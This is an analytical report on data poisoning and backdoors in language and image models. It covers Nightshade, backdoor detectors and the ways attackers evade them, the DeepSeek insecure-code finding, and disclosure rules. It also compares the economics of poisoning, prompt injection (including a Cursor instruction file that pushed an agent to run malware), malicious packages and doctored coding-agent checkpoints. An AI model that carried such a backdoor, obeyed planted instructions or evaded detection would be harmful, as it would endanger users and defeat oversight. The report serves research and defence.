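Some artists use a similar form of protest against text-to-image models. Nightshade, a free tool from the University of Chicago, changes the pixels of a picture so slightly that a dog still looks like a dog to a person. But the part of the model that turns pictures into numbers produces numbers similar to those for something else, such as a cat. The caption still mentions a dog, so a model trained on enough of these pictures begins to draw cats when users ask for dogs.

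Shan, Ding and colleagues presented the method in a 2023 paper and released the tool in January 2024. In their experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt a single concept in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image model, and the damage spread to related concepts. So few were enough because even a huge image dataset contains relatively few pictures of most individual things, and only those pictures dilute the poison. The researchers also tested several defenses, such as discarding pictures that don't match their captions, but these had limited effect. However, they put the altered pictures into the training data themselves, so they did not show that artists could get enough of them into a company's dataset.

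Later work suggests that a company could remove the changes Nightshade makes to pictures. In 2025, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues built LightShed, a tool that recognized Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy in their tests and could then remove much of the perturbation. A company can apply a newer tool like this to pictures it copied years earlier, as with photos cloaked against face recognition.

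No one has publicly shown that Nightshade damaged a released image model. Artists would struggle to observe such damage, because a developer whose new model drew cats when asked for dogs could discard it and go back to an earlier checkpoint.

### Is "poisoning" the right word?

DFRLab believes poisoning is already under way and expects it to get worse. Common Crawl archived few Pravda pages until late 2024, so tests of older models can't rule out an effect on newer ones. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* also treats the anti-AI movement as data poisoning, and calls it both a protest and "a genuine security concern".

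The objection to counting them is that the best-known successes have come through search. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, a post by the security expert Schneier, describes a journalist who ranked himself first in an invented hot-dog-eating contest on his own website. Chatbots repeated the claim within 24 hours, far too soon for them to have learned it in pretraining. If any page written to influence a chatbot counts as poisoning, so does a lot of marketing. Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, told AdNews that the same activity "might be poisoning, or it might be a brand campaign", depending on one's perspective.

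Alyukov and colleagues also see a danger in using the word broadly. Russian campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and alarmed reports about infected chatbots help them do it.

For a user who gets a false answer, the route makes little difference. It matters a great deal to the company that has to fix the problem, as DFRLab itself stresses, because blocking a domain stops retrieval at once, while removing something from a model's weights may require retraining. Demos, a British think tank, keeps the distinction in its terminology. It uses "RAG poisoning" for false material on credible-looking sites that chatbots find by searching, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). (RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers.)

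The objectors are right about the DuckDuckGo answer and the hot-dog contest, which were retrieval poisoning. But Poison Fountain and Nightshade count as training poisoning if the term includes attempts that haven't been shown to work, because their makers designed them to corrupt training. Pravda is harder to classify because its operators can hope the same articles will work through both training and retrieval, but so far only retrieval has demonstrably worked.

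## Would anyone notice a poisoned model?

Nobody has publicly shown that an outsider planted a backdoor in a major deployed model. Either no such attack has succeeded, or some have succeeded and stayed hidden. The lack of public cases is strong evidence that no attack has succeeded only if someone would probably have discovered a successful one, worked out what it was and told the public.

### Why ordinary tests miss backdoors

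A developer tests a new model on thousands of prepared questions and tasks. None of these contains the trigger, so a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one, as *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* found. The developer can't try every possible trigger either. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, smaller than that of many language models, allows about a billion two-token sequences and 33 trillion three-token ones. At a million prompts a second, trying every three-token sequence once would take just over a year, and trying every four-token sequence would take about 33,000 years.

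A tester who uses the right trigger may still not activate the backdoor. In the agent study, 2,500 poison documents produced a backdoor so weak that a tester who tried the trigger 100 times would have about a 7% chance of seeing the command at least once. The tester also has to recognize the payload. Gibberish is easy to notice, but an outdated encryption setting looks like a mistake that unpoisoned models also make.

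### Searching the training data

Another approach is to look for the poison in the training data instead of the backdoor in the model. For most commercial models, only the developer can do this. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the official template asks for the largest web domains they scraped. An outsider can't tell from such a list which pages survived filtering, and a small gardening site wouldn't be on it.

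A few developers publish everything they train on. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that takes an answer from an Olmo model, searches trillions of tokens of training data for passages that match it word for word, and shows the documents they came from. The search covers data from every stage of training and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of roughly 450 tokens. If the gardener had poisoned an Olmo model, a user could find her pages within seconds, provided the model had reproduced one of her poems rather than generated a new one.

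A search can also start from text that someone already suspects. The Nepenthes page that Zhang and colleagues found among 443 million FineWeb documents matched the timestamp of a copy in Common Crawl to the second, so they could trace it from the trap through the crawl into the dataset. FineWeb's language filter had rated this nonsense as English with 98.5% confidence. Searches on this scale are fairly new. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025), a report on indexing FineWeb, notes that a 2021 study of harmful content in Common Crawl covered only 1% of the files because of hardware limits.

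Exact matching fails when the text changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace did much worse than another method at finding the source of code snippets longer than 15 tokens when variables had been renamed, because each new name breaks the match. An attacker can also leave the trigger and payload out of the data. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) poisoned less than 0.005% of the tokens to teach a model a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared in its training data. They intended this to help dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but if an attacker used the same method, a text search for the secret would also find nothing.

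### Microsoft's scanner

Detectors examine the finished model, so they work without the training data. A Microsoft detector, presented in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), has the most thorough published tests on language models. It uses the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the poisoned training examples.

The scanner first gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn in its chat format. The model then writes a user's message, often reproducing one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words, then looks for strings that recur in the results, using a technique from biology for finding patterns in DNA.

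The scanner then puts pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions. When a piece is a real trigger, the model tends to process it almost separately from the rest of the prompt, produce more predictable next words, and give a different answer than it otherwise would. The scanner keeps the ten pieces that show these effects most strongly and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers to a set of test questions.

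The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that made them print a fixed phrase, and five of the six with one that made them write insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger either did not stand out in the text the model had produced or did not make the top ten.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated it about half the time. Partial triggers may help less against poison from the web, since Souly and colleagues found that a little clean training stopped their models from responding to phrases that only resembled the trigger.

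None of the 13 clean models caused a false alarm, but with so few models tested, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). That would be far too high for a website that hosts thousands of models.

The researchers fine-tuned nearly all the backdoored models themselves, on data containing a lot of poison. A model might memorize a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset much less strongly, and if they were articles, prompting it with a chat marker might not make it reproduce them. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for memorized poison in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence of it. Microsoft adds that the scanner can't examine a model available only through an online service, which excludes most leading commercial models unless their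 developers run it.

### Looking inside a model

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) also searches for triggers, but by looking for words that have an unusual effect on the numbers a model uses to represent a text. In a clean version of BERT, the numbers for a text with and without an added word had a similarity of 0.97, where 1 means identical. In a backdoored version, adding the trigger reduced the similarity to 0.08 and made the numbers for different texts almost identical to one another. The paper reports that the method found at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 pretrained models. But it assumes an attacker who controls all of pretraining and can force this clustering, which someone who publishes web pages can't do.

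Other detectors monitor a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes a prompt. The simplest is a linear probe, which uses a weighted sum of these numbers as a suspicion score. Researchers often grade such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a random triggered case scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, probes have reached an AUROC above 0.99 on models with known backdoors, even when the examples used to build the probe did not reveal the trigger.

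*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider test from a research program run by IARPA, a US intelligence agency. The best probe for each backdoor scored 0.935 on average. The average was 0.998 when the poisoned data always placed the payload directly after the trigger, but 0.865 when the payload appeared at a random later point in the text.

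*LLM Forensics* (2026) separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly in models with one and eight billion parameters, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Activation monitoring in general can detect a backdoor only when someone triggers it.

Detectors that look for abnormal activations may also be worse at catching backdoors from pretraining. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models whose developers had deliberately put harmless triggers into the pretraining data. It argues that such backdoors work through the model's normal machinery, so these detectors can miss them. The triggers in the study change the language of the output, which models can already do. A payload less like ordinary behavior might look different inside the model.

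Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a clean one, which they first train on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Since these prompts don't include the trigger, the clean model learns to imitate only the suspect's ordinary behavior. The researchers then give both models a much wider range of prompts and look for the ones where the models' activations differ most. In the gardener's case, even a question about plastic watering cans might produce an unusually large difference.

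The researchers scored how well this method ranked the most relevant of 518 groups of prompts at the top, with 1 as a perfect score. The score was 0.78 for a backdoor triggered by gushing praise of Harry Potter, compared with 0.18 for a random order. For a backdoor triggered by a rare string, it was 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order. A defender might get worse results, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. They reasoned that any large collection would contain some.

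### Weak backdoors and prepared attackers

The detectors in the IARPA program did best on strong backdoors. In a round with language models, the four best detectors all scored a perfect 1.0 on backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Their scores varied widely on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, and the worst was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to the scores. Still, the agent study suggests that a few thousand poison documents on the web would produce only a weak backdoor, if any.

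An attacker who trains the model can also train it to evade a known detector. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested by examining the weights without running the model. When the attacker's training penalized whatever the detector measured, the detector found neither of two backdoors, and both still worked every time. Haselhorst and colleagues tried a similar attack on their own detection method and could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Someone who only publishes web pages can't add such a penalty, so this problem mainly concerns doctored checkpoints.

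A different kind of trigger could also defeat detectors that search for suspicious strings. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues built backdoors that respond to the position of tokens in the input rather than to particular words.

| Detector | What the defender needs | What has to be true of the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | The model's weights | The trigger is a fixed string, and the model has memorized its poison |
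| Zhao and colleagues | The weights and some clean text | The triggers are words that make different texts look alike to the model |
| Khilar | The weights | It came from fine-tuning that did not target the detector |
| Haselhorst and colleagues | The weights, a clean model and varied prompts | Some of the prompts resemble the trigger |
| Activation probes | The activations while the model runs | Someone uses the trigger, and the payload leaves a recognizable trace |

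All of these detectors need access to the inside of the model. A user of a closed commercial model can only ask it questions.

### A suspicious pattern in DeepSeek's code

Finding strange behavior in a model is not enough to establish whether someone caused it deliberately, or who did. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reported that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight Chinese model, wrote less secure code when its instructions mentioned subjects politically sensitive in China.

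CrowdStrike, a security company, gave the model 50 programming tasks. It combined each task with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions, which differed only in who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model, and had another language model rate the security of each answer. A person checked 85 of the ratings and found that the rating model had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

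The model's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time when the instructions mentioned no customer, and 27.2% of the time when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this difference of eight percentage points as an increase of almost 50%, which is correct in relative terms. It also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after working out a detailed plan.

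The Tibet result is weaker than it looks from the total of 30,250 answers, because each version of the instructions produced only 250. The comparison is between 68 vulnerable answers for Tibet and about 48 for the baseline. If the answers were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large in about 3% of comparisons, and CrowdStrike could make about 120 comparisons with the baseline. A pattern across several related subjects is harder to explain by chance, but CrowdStrike did not publish the rates for the other subjects or describe a correction for the number of comparisons.

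If the effect is real, it could have arisen without sabotage, and CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code on purpose. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to comply. CrowdStrike suggests that the model could have learned to associate certain groups with something bad and then behaved badly in general when they came up, including in its code, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A simpler possible explanation is that a model with a strong tendency to refuse a customer writes worse code when it doesn't refuse.

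Even deliberate sabotage by DeepSeek would not be poisoning by an outsider. Researchers could look for an outsider's influence by testing the pretrained model that DeepSeek used to build R1, since its weights are also public. If the effect appeared only after post-training, poisoned web pages would be an unlikely cause. If the pretrained model already showed the effect, researchers would still have to distinguish planted text from ordinary writing about Tibet.

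Detectors don't solve this problem. The method of Haselhorst and colleagues also picked up political censorship in Qwen2.5, another Chinese model, though nobody had alleged that it had a backdoor. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can develop "natural trojans", which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts caused false alarms throughout the program, and attackers can exploit them much like planted backdoors.

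### What developers have to disclose

A developer can search its own training data and might find poison that no outsider could find. Current rules would seldom require the developer to tell the public.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. A backdoor that the developer removed before anyone used it would not normally qualify. A voluntary code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which might include a planted backdoor, but those reports go to the regulator too.

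California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office within 15 days. Tampering with a model's weights counts only if the tampering results in death or injury, and the other categories mostly concern catastrophic risks or loss of control. Poison that led a model to write insecure code or to send a user's money to a thief would probably not qualify. The law also exempts the reports from public-records requests, and the state publishes only anonymized summaries.

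A developer's silence is weak evidence that it has found no backdoors. A developer that found one would have commercial reasons to fix it quietly, and admitting to it might encourage other attackers.

### What the missing cases prove

Suppose that N attacks have succeeded and that each had the same probability d of public discovery, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no cases is then:

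P(no known cases) = (1 − d)^N

| d | 10 successful attacks | 50 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
| 50% | 0.1% | Practically zero |

Someone who starts out thinking zero attacks and ten attacks are equally likely should lower the probability of ten from 50% to 37% if d is 5%, or to about 0.1% if d is 50%. The conclusion depends almost entirely on d, which nobody has measured.

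The value of d could easily be low, because the public hears of an attack only if someone comes across the payload, realizes that something is wrong, traces it to planted data and publishes the finding. If the chances of these steps were 80%, 50%, 25% and 50%, d would be 5%.

Users of popular products do notice harmful answers, as they did with the theft through ChatGPT and with DuckDuckGo's false report of Donald Trump's death. But in both cases the cause was probably a web search, which is easier to trace than training data. Outsiders still can't tell whether the models memorized or guessed the scam addresses in *Scam2Prompt*. Deliberate searches could also raise d, but the 2023 search for swapped images covered only one method of attack, and the detector results apply mainly to strong backdoors in models whose weights are available.

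The best way to measure d would be a blind trial. A developer could plant harmless backdoors in some models through their pretraining data, leave others clean, and let independent teams look for the backdoors with only the access outsiders normally have.

Without such a trial, uncertainty about d weakens the inference. Suppose there is an even chance that d is 10% for every attack or that it is zero for every attack because nobody outside the companies can trace one. The average is 5%, but the chance of seeing no cases after 50 attacks is about 50%, compared with 8% if d were known to be 5%. This concern is realistic because undisclosed training data makes every attack on a closed model harder to discover.

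The value of d also depends on what the attacker does with the backdoor. If each use has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to public discovery, a backdoor used to steal from 5,000 people has a 99% chance of being discovered, while one used ten times has a 1% chance. Profitable attacks usually need many victims, and victims who lose money have a reason to complain. A gibberish attack is even easier to notice, though people might take it for an ordinary malfunction. Agents that run an attacker's command can leave a record of it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* recommends checking such commands before they run, which would stop some attacks and reveal others.

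The lack of known cases is therefore strong evidence against large-scale theft through backdoors, unless investigators have repeatedly mistaken the cause. It is much weaker evidence against backdoors that attackers have planted but not yet used. If ten conspicuous attacks had succeeded, each with a 50% chance of discovery, at least one would almost certainly be known by now. With forty dormant backdoors, each with a 1% chance of discovery, there would be a 67% chance that none had been found.

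## Do attackers have easier options?

Successful attacks may also be rare because few people have tried. According to this economic explanation, poisoning pretraining data isn't worth the effort. A thief who wants a programmer's passwords can steal them the same day by getting one malicious file onto the programmer's computer, without having to change what a language model has learned.

### Five routes compared

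Besides poisoning training data, an attacker can use prompt injection, retrieval poisoning, a doctored model checkpoint or a malicious software package. A package is reusable code that programmers download from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Attackers can publish a package under a misleading name or take over the account of a popular package's maintainer. The entries in the table are rough because each method covers many kinds of attack.

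| Route | Cost | Delay | Certainty | Choice of victim | Testing beforehand | Updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining poisoning | Cheap to write, expensive to place | Months or years | Low, with no confirmation | Only through the trigger | Only on a stand-in model | Impossible once the developer has copied the data |
| Prompt injection | Very low | Until an agent reads the text | Varies, but the attacker can keep trying | Good, if the attacker can reach the victim's files or messages | On the product the victim uses | Until the agent reads the text |
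| Retrieval poisoning | Low | Hours or days | Moderate on obscure subjects | By subject | By asking the chatbot | At any time |
| Malicious package | Moderate, often a stolen account | Minutes to days | High once someone installs it | Users of the package | On the attacker's own computer | With a new version, until the registry removes it |
| Doctored checkpoint | Low to train, higher to promote | Until people adopt the model | High for the backdoor, low for adoption | People who choose that model | On the finished model | Only with a new upload |

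The biggest practical difference is how quickly the attacker gets feedback. Someone who hides an instruction on a web page can test it on the chatbot the victim uses, reword it and try again within minutes. A poisoner has to choose the poisoned data before the developer trains the model, and finds out whether the attack worked only after the model's release.

Poisoning does have the advantage of lasting longer. A registry can delete a malicious package within hours, while a backdoor can stay in a model for as long as people use it. But attackers can get some of this persistence more easily. Some assistants save notes about a user between conversations, and an attacker who gets a false note saved can influence later answers without changing the model's weights. Microsoft calls this memory poisoning.

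### Miasma

In early June 2026, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories (collections of project files). The Hacker News (2026) linked the incident to Miasma, a worm that steals programmers' passwords and access tokens and uses them to infect more projects.

The attacker had used a contributor's account to add five files to a repository, according to the security company StepSecurity. The files targeted four programming tools. A project can set a program to run at the start of every session in the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI, or when someone opens its folder in the editor VS Code. The attacker used these settings to start the malware. For Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, the attacker wrote an instruction that presented running the malware as a normal part of setting up the project.

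Only the Cursor file was prompt injection. The other three methods did not depend on a language model's behavior, and none of the four changed a model's weights. 404 Media's headline, *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users*, is accurate, but a reader could easily think someone had tampered with Claude or Gemini.

It is unclear how far the attack spread within Microsoft. GitHub disabled 73 repositories, but StepSecurity described a single malicious change. Microsoft said it had removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". It later said they were back online after a review, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026).

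The attackers probably didn't need to break in from scratch. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma reaches Azure* reports that in May, someone had published three malicious versions of an official Microsoft package with about 417,000 downloads a month. StepSecurity traced both attacks to the same contributor account and suggested three possible explanations: Microsoft had not replaced all the stolen credentials, the worm had stolen new ones from the contributor, or the attacker had used another account and forged the author's name.

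For an attacker, this route had clear advantages over poisoning. One change to a repository reached users of four tools, and the malware could start stealing as soon as a programmer opened the project. The attack then became even easier to repeat. On 10 June, Clubic's *Le code source d'une des pires cyberattaques de 2026* (2026) reported that the worm's complete code was freely available on GitHub, so anyone able to copy a repository could reuse it.

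### More attacks on AI developers' tools

Similar thefts followed in the autumn. In October, attackers put malware into LiteLLM, a package that lets a program use many different language models. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces how the malware used Python's startup process to run and steal credentials. In November, attackers published two malicious releases of Microsoft's package for building agents. The releases stole credentials for Microsoft's cloud and for GitHub's automation service, according to *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026). Both appeared within about half an hour, according to *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

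On 29 October, Cursor's marketplace offered a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), an Anthropic employee said the company's own download channels were unaffected. Hall (2026), in *Official Claude Code Extension Compromise*, found that the extension tried to give the attacker lasting remote access to the user's computer. Security researchers also call this a backdoor, but it is in the computer's software and is unrelated to what Claude learned in training.

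There is less evidence of criminals using prompt injection against coding agents. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) describes one case, which the security company Forever Security found on a customer's computer. A text file in the Downloads folder contained instructions for a coding agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any of the package's code ran, but could not determine how the file got there. Similar files worked against both Codex and Claude Code in the company's tests.

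Experiments suggest that the method is practical. An agent asked to fix an issue (a bug report or request) may also read the comments, documents and websites attached to it, so an attacker has many places to hide an instruction. Researchers at Concordia University wrote 696 malicious variants of six real issues from two open-source projects, and *IssueTrojanBench* (Vaughan, 2026) reports a headline attack success rate of 79%.

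Attackers can also reach programmers without involving AI. Microsoft found a campaign that disguised malicious repositories as programming tests for job applicants, who expect to download and run unfamiliar code.

### What security staff report

These cases show that attackers use the other routes, but not that they considered poisoning and rejected it. The sample is also biased, because stolen passwords and malicious files leave evidence that investigators know how to find, whereas a poisoned model might not.

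Surveys of practitioners could correct for this, but the available ones cover worries about attacks more than experience of them. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). The interviewees named poisoning more often than any other attack on machine learning as the one that would affect them most. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024) and concluded that researchers often assume an attacker has more access than real systems allow. That supports the view that access is an obstacle, but neither study counts confirmed poisoning attacks.

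Such a count would be hard to interpret anyway. Practitioners can report only the attacks they have noticed, and they may mean different things by "poisoning". Kovacs's headline calls Microsoft's releases "poisoned", so someone whose company had installed one could truthfully report AI poisoning in a survey.

### Malware beside a model

The same confusion arises when attackers use websites that host models. In May 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. It copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the script first ran decoy code with fake training output. On Windows computers, it then downloaded a program that stole saved passwords, browser cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots.

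The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer says these numbers were almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two automatic patterns. The number of people who ran the script is unknown but was probably far below 244,000.

The script did the damage, not a poisoned model or a doctored checkpoint. It would have worked just as well if the repository had contained OpenAI's genuine weights or no weights at all. Someone who loaded only the weights with their own software would not have run it. A malware scanner could catch the script, but not a backdoor in the weights.

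The attackers could also replace the malware at any time without touching the repository, because the script fetched its next command from a public text-sharing site. Poisoners mostly lack this ability. HiddenLayer found nearly the same script in six more repositories, which had been uploaded two weeks earlier under the names of popular models.

This case is unusually good evidence for the economic explanation. The attackers controlled the whole repository, so they didn't have to get into someone's training data. They could have uploaded a model with a backdoor, but they chose ordinary password-stealing malware. They may have lacked the skill to add a backdoor, though doing so takes only modest skill.

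### Doctored coding models

According to TechNews, Katie Paxton-Fear spent less than $100 and about an hour on her experiment with ten malicious training examples, which the press covered in July 2026. The TechNews headline also described larger models as more at risk. Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* argues that an auditor can at least search ordinary code for suspicious addresses and permissions, but can't read a model's hidden objectives from its weights.

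Mada's five doctored coding models show how precise such a backdoor can be. Each repaired security flaws correctly in ordinary projects, but in code from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, it also added one harmless extra line. The trigger was the project itself, which the models recognized from file paths and coding style, so a programmer working on Linux would supply it without any help from the attacker. Mada included other operating-system kernels in the training as counterexamples so that they would not activate the backdoor.

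In November 2026, Minnich and colleagues warned that doctored checkpoints and poisoned datasets could cause coding agents to run malicious code. Three of them also contributed to the most detailed of these experiments, described in *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026). A coding agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that passes files to the model and runs its commands. In this experiment, when the trigger appears in a file or another tool's output, the model issues the attacker's command in the correct format and the harness executes it.

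The researchers fine-tuned models on recorded coding sessions, some with the trigger and the harmful command. They could also include matching sessions without either, to teach the models to issue the command only when the trigger was present. The fine-tuning implanted the backdoor but made the models worse at programming. A second stage of training rewarded the models for solving ordinary tasks, which restored most or all of the lost ability and left the backdoor in place.

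The experiments covered two open-weight models, three harnesses and three payloads. The highest attack success rate, meaning the chance that a single triggered input produces the payload, was 96.2%. Some backdoored models scored higher than the originals on standard tests, so users would have a good reason to choose them. The attacker can make the backdoor work across harnesses or restrict it to one.

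Backdooring an agent still took more work than backdooring a chatbot. Syros and colleagues had to train the model to mention the trigger in its written reasoning before acting, and the attack almost never worked without this step. A user who read the reasoning might therefore notice something odd.

An attacker who controls the whole checkpoint avoids most of the problems that a web poisoner faces. The poison doesn't have to survive filtering, and it faces clean post-training only if the user adds it. The attacker chooses the learning rate, the order of the examples and the number of passes, all of which affected success in the poisoning experiments. If results vary between runs, the attacker can train several models and publish the best. They can also test the model in the harness that victims are likely to use, and check that known detectors miss the backdoor.

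But the attacker then has to persuade people to download an unfamiliar model. As Syros and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker loses control of the model after publishing it and can't choose who runs it. Fake likes can attract attention, as they did on Hugging Face, but a large company is unlikely to replace its main coding model because another model appears on a trending list. Publishing a checkpoint also lets investigators examine the weights.

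### An illustrative calculation

An attacker's expected profit from any of these routes is:

Expected value = V × P(entry) × P(survival) × P(activation) / (1 + r)^t − C

V is the payoff if the attack works, C is the cost, t is the delay in years and r is the annual discount rate on later payoffs. For poisoning, entry means enough poison documents reach the training data, survival means the backdoor remains after post-training, and activation means a worthwhile victim triggers it and the payload works. For the other routes, entry means the malicious material reaches a target, survival means nobody removes or blocks it in time, and activation means it has the intended effect.

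All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration. In this example, a criminal would earn $200,000 from any successful attack and discounts future income by 50% a year, because police may seize servers and victims may change their software.

| Route | Entry | Survival | Activation | Delay | Cost | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining poisoning | 30% | 30% | 20% | 18 months | $5,000 | −$3,000 |
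| Doctored checkpoint | 5% | 90% | 30% | 6 months | $2,000 | $200 |
| Retrieval poisoning | 30% | 50% | 10% | 1 month | $500 | $2,400 |
| Prompt injection | 50% | 20% | 50% | 1 month | $1,000 | $8,700 |
| Malicious package | 20% | 80% | 90% | 1 month | $10,000 | $17,800 |

For poisoning, the three probabilities multiply to 1.8%, which reduces the $200,000 payoff to an expected $3,600. Discounting for the 18-month delay reduces that to about $2,000, less than the $5,000 cost. The low chance of success matters more than the delay in this example, since a criminal who didn't discount at all would still lose $1,400 on average.

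The result depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured for a commercial model. If the chance of survival were 90% instead of 30%, poisoning would earn about $900, so the calculation can't prove that poisoning loses money. Even then, the malicious package would be worth about 20 times as much, so a criminal with time for only one attack should still choose the package.

### Attackers with other aims

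A state can wait longer than a criminal and may value success more. With a payoff of $20 million and a discount rate of 5%, poisoning in the example would be worth about $330,000 and the malicious package about $2.9 million, so patience alone does not make poisoning the better choice. Someone spent about two years earning the trust of the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used data-compression tool, and then hid a backdoor in it, which a Microsoft engineer discovered in March 2024. The attacker, who many security researchers suspect was a state, had the patience for poisoning but attacked a package.

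A state can fund several routes at once, however, including poisoning if its expected value is positive. Poisoning may also have a larger payoff. Banerjee, writing for the newsletter of a compute policy team, imagines Chinese intelligence officers in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at leading American technology companies. Until then, the officers have had to compromise each system separately, and defenders have often repaired the flaws. A backdoor in a widely used coding model could affect many systems at once. In the example, poisoning would match the package if its payoff were between eight and nine times as large, which is conceivable for a model that writes code for thousands of companies.

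The scenario shows a weakness in the economic explanation, though it is fiction and not evidence that any state has such a plan. A state that wants long-term access has reason to leave a backdoor unused for years, and dormant backdoors are the hardest kind to find.

An insider, such as an employee or contractor who prepares post-training data, might have a 90% chance of getting poison in and a 90% chance that it survives. With a shorter delay of six months and the other numbers unchanged, the attack would be worth about $21,500, more than the malicious package. The calculation leaves out the risk of dismissal or prison, which is greater for an insider because the developer might trace the data to them. This risk and the small number of people with access may explain the lack of cases better than the existence of easier attacks. An outsider could try to gain the same access by stealing an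 AI developer's credentials, as the attackers in the LiteLLM case might have done, but the known thefts have not led to any reported poisoning.

For protesters, the other routes may not be a substitute for poisoning. The organizers of Poison Fountain want to damage models, and stealing a programmer's passwords would not do that. If the economic explanation is right, we would expect people with such aims to attempt poisoning even if it rarely works, and they do. Propagandists have little reason to choose between routes, because the same article can be both retrieved by search and used as training data.

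The explanation fits thieves best, including the fraudsters behind the fake trading interface.

### When the model can run commands

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker in a coding agent than in a code-completion model. A poisoned code-completion model only suggests insecure code. A programmer has to accept the suggestion, a company has to deploy the code, and the attacker has to find the resulting program and exploit the flaw. An agent can run the attacker's command immediately, as the models in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* did, and it often has the user's permissions.

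Agents could make poisoning profitable without making it the best option. If they tripled the payoff of every route in the example, the expected value of poisoning would rise from a loss of $3,000 to a profit of about $900, while that of the malicious package would be about $73,500. The permissions that make a poisoned agent dangerous also increase the harm an agent can do when it follows instructions in a planted file or installs a malicious package.

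Poisoning could become more attractive if defenders got better at blocking the easier attacks. Programming tools could refuse to run a project's startup programs without permission, registries could check new releases before publishing them, and developers could train agents to ignore instructions in the files they read. None of these measures would stop a backdoor with a natural trigger, because the input would contain nothing malicious to block. Limits on what an agent may do without approval would reduce what attackers gain from poisoning as well as from the other attacks.
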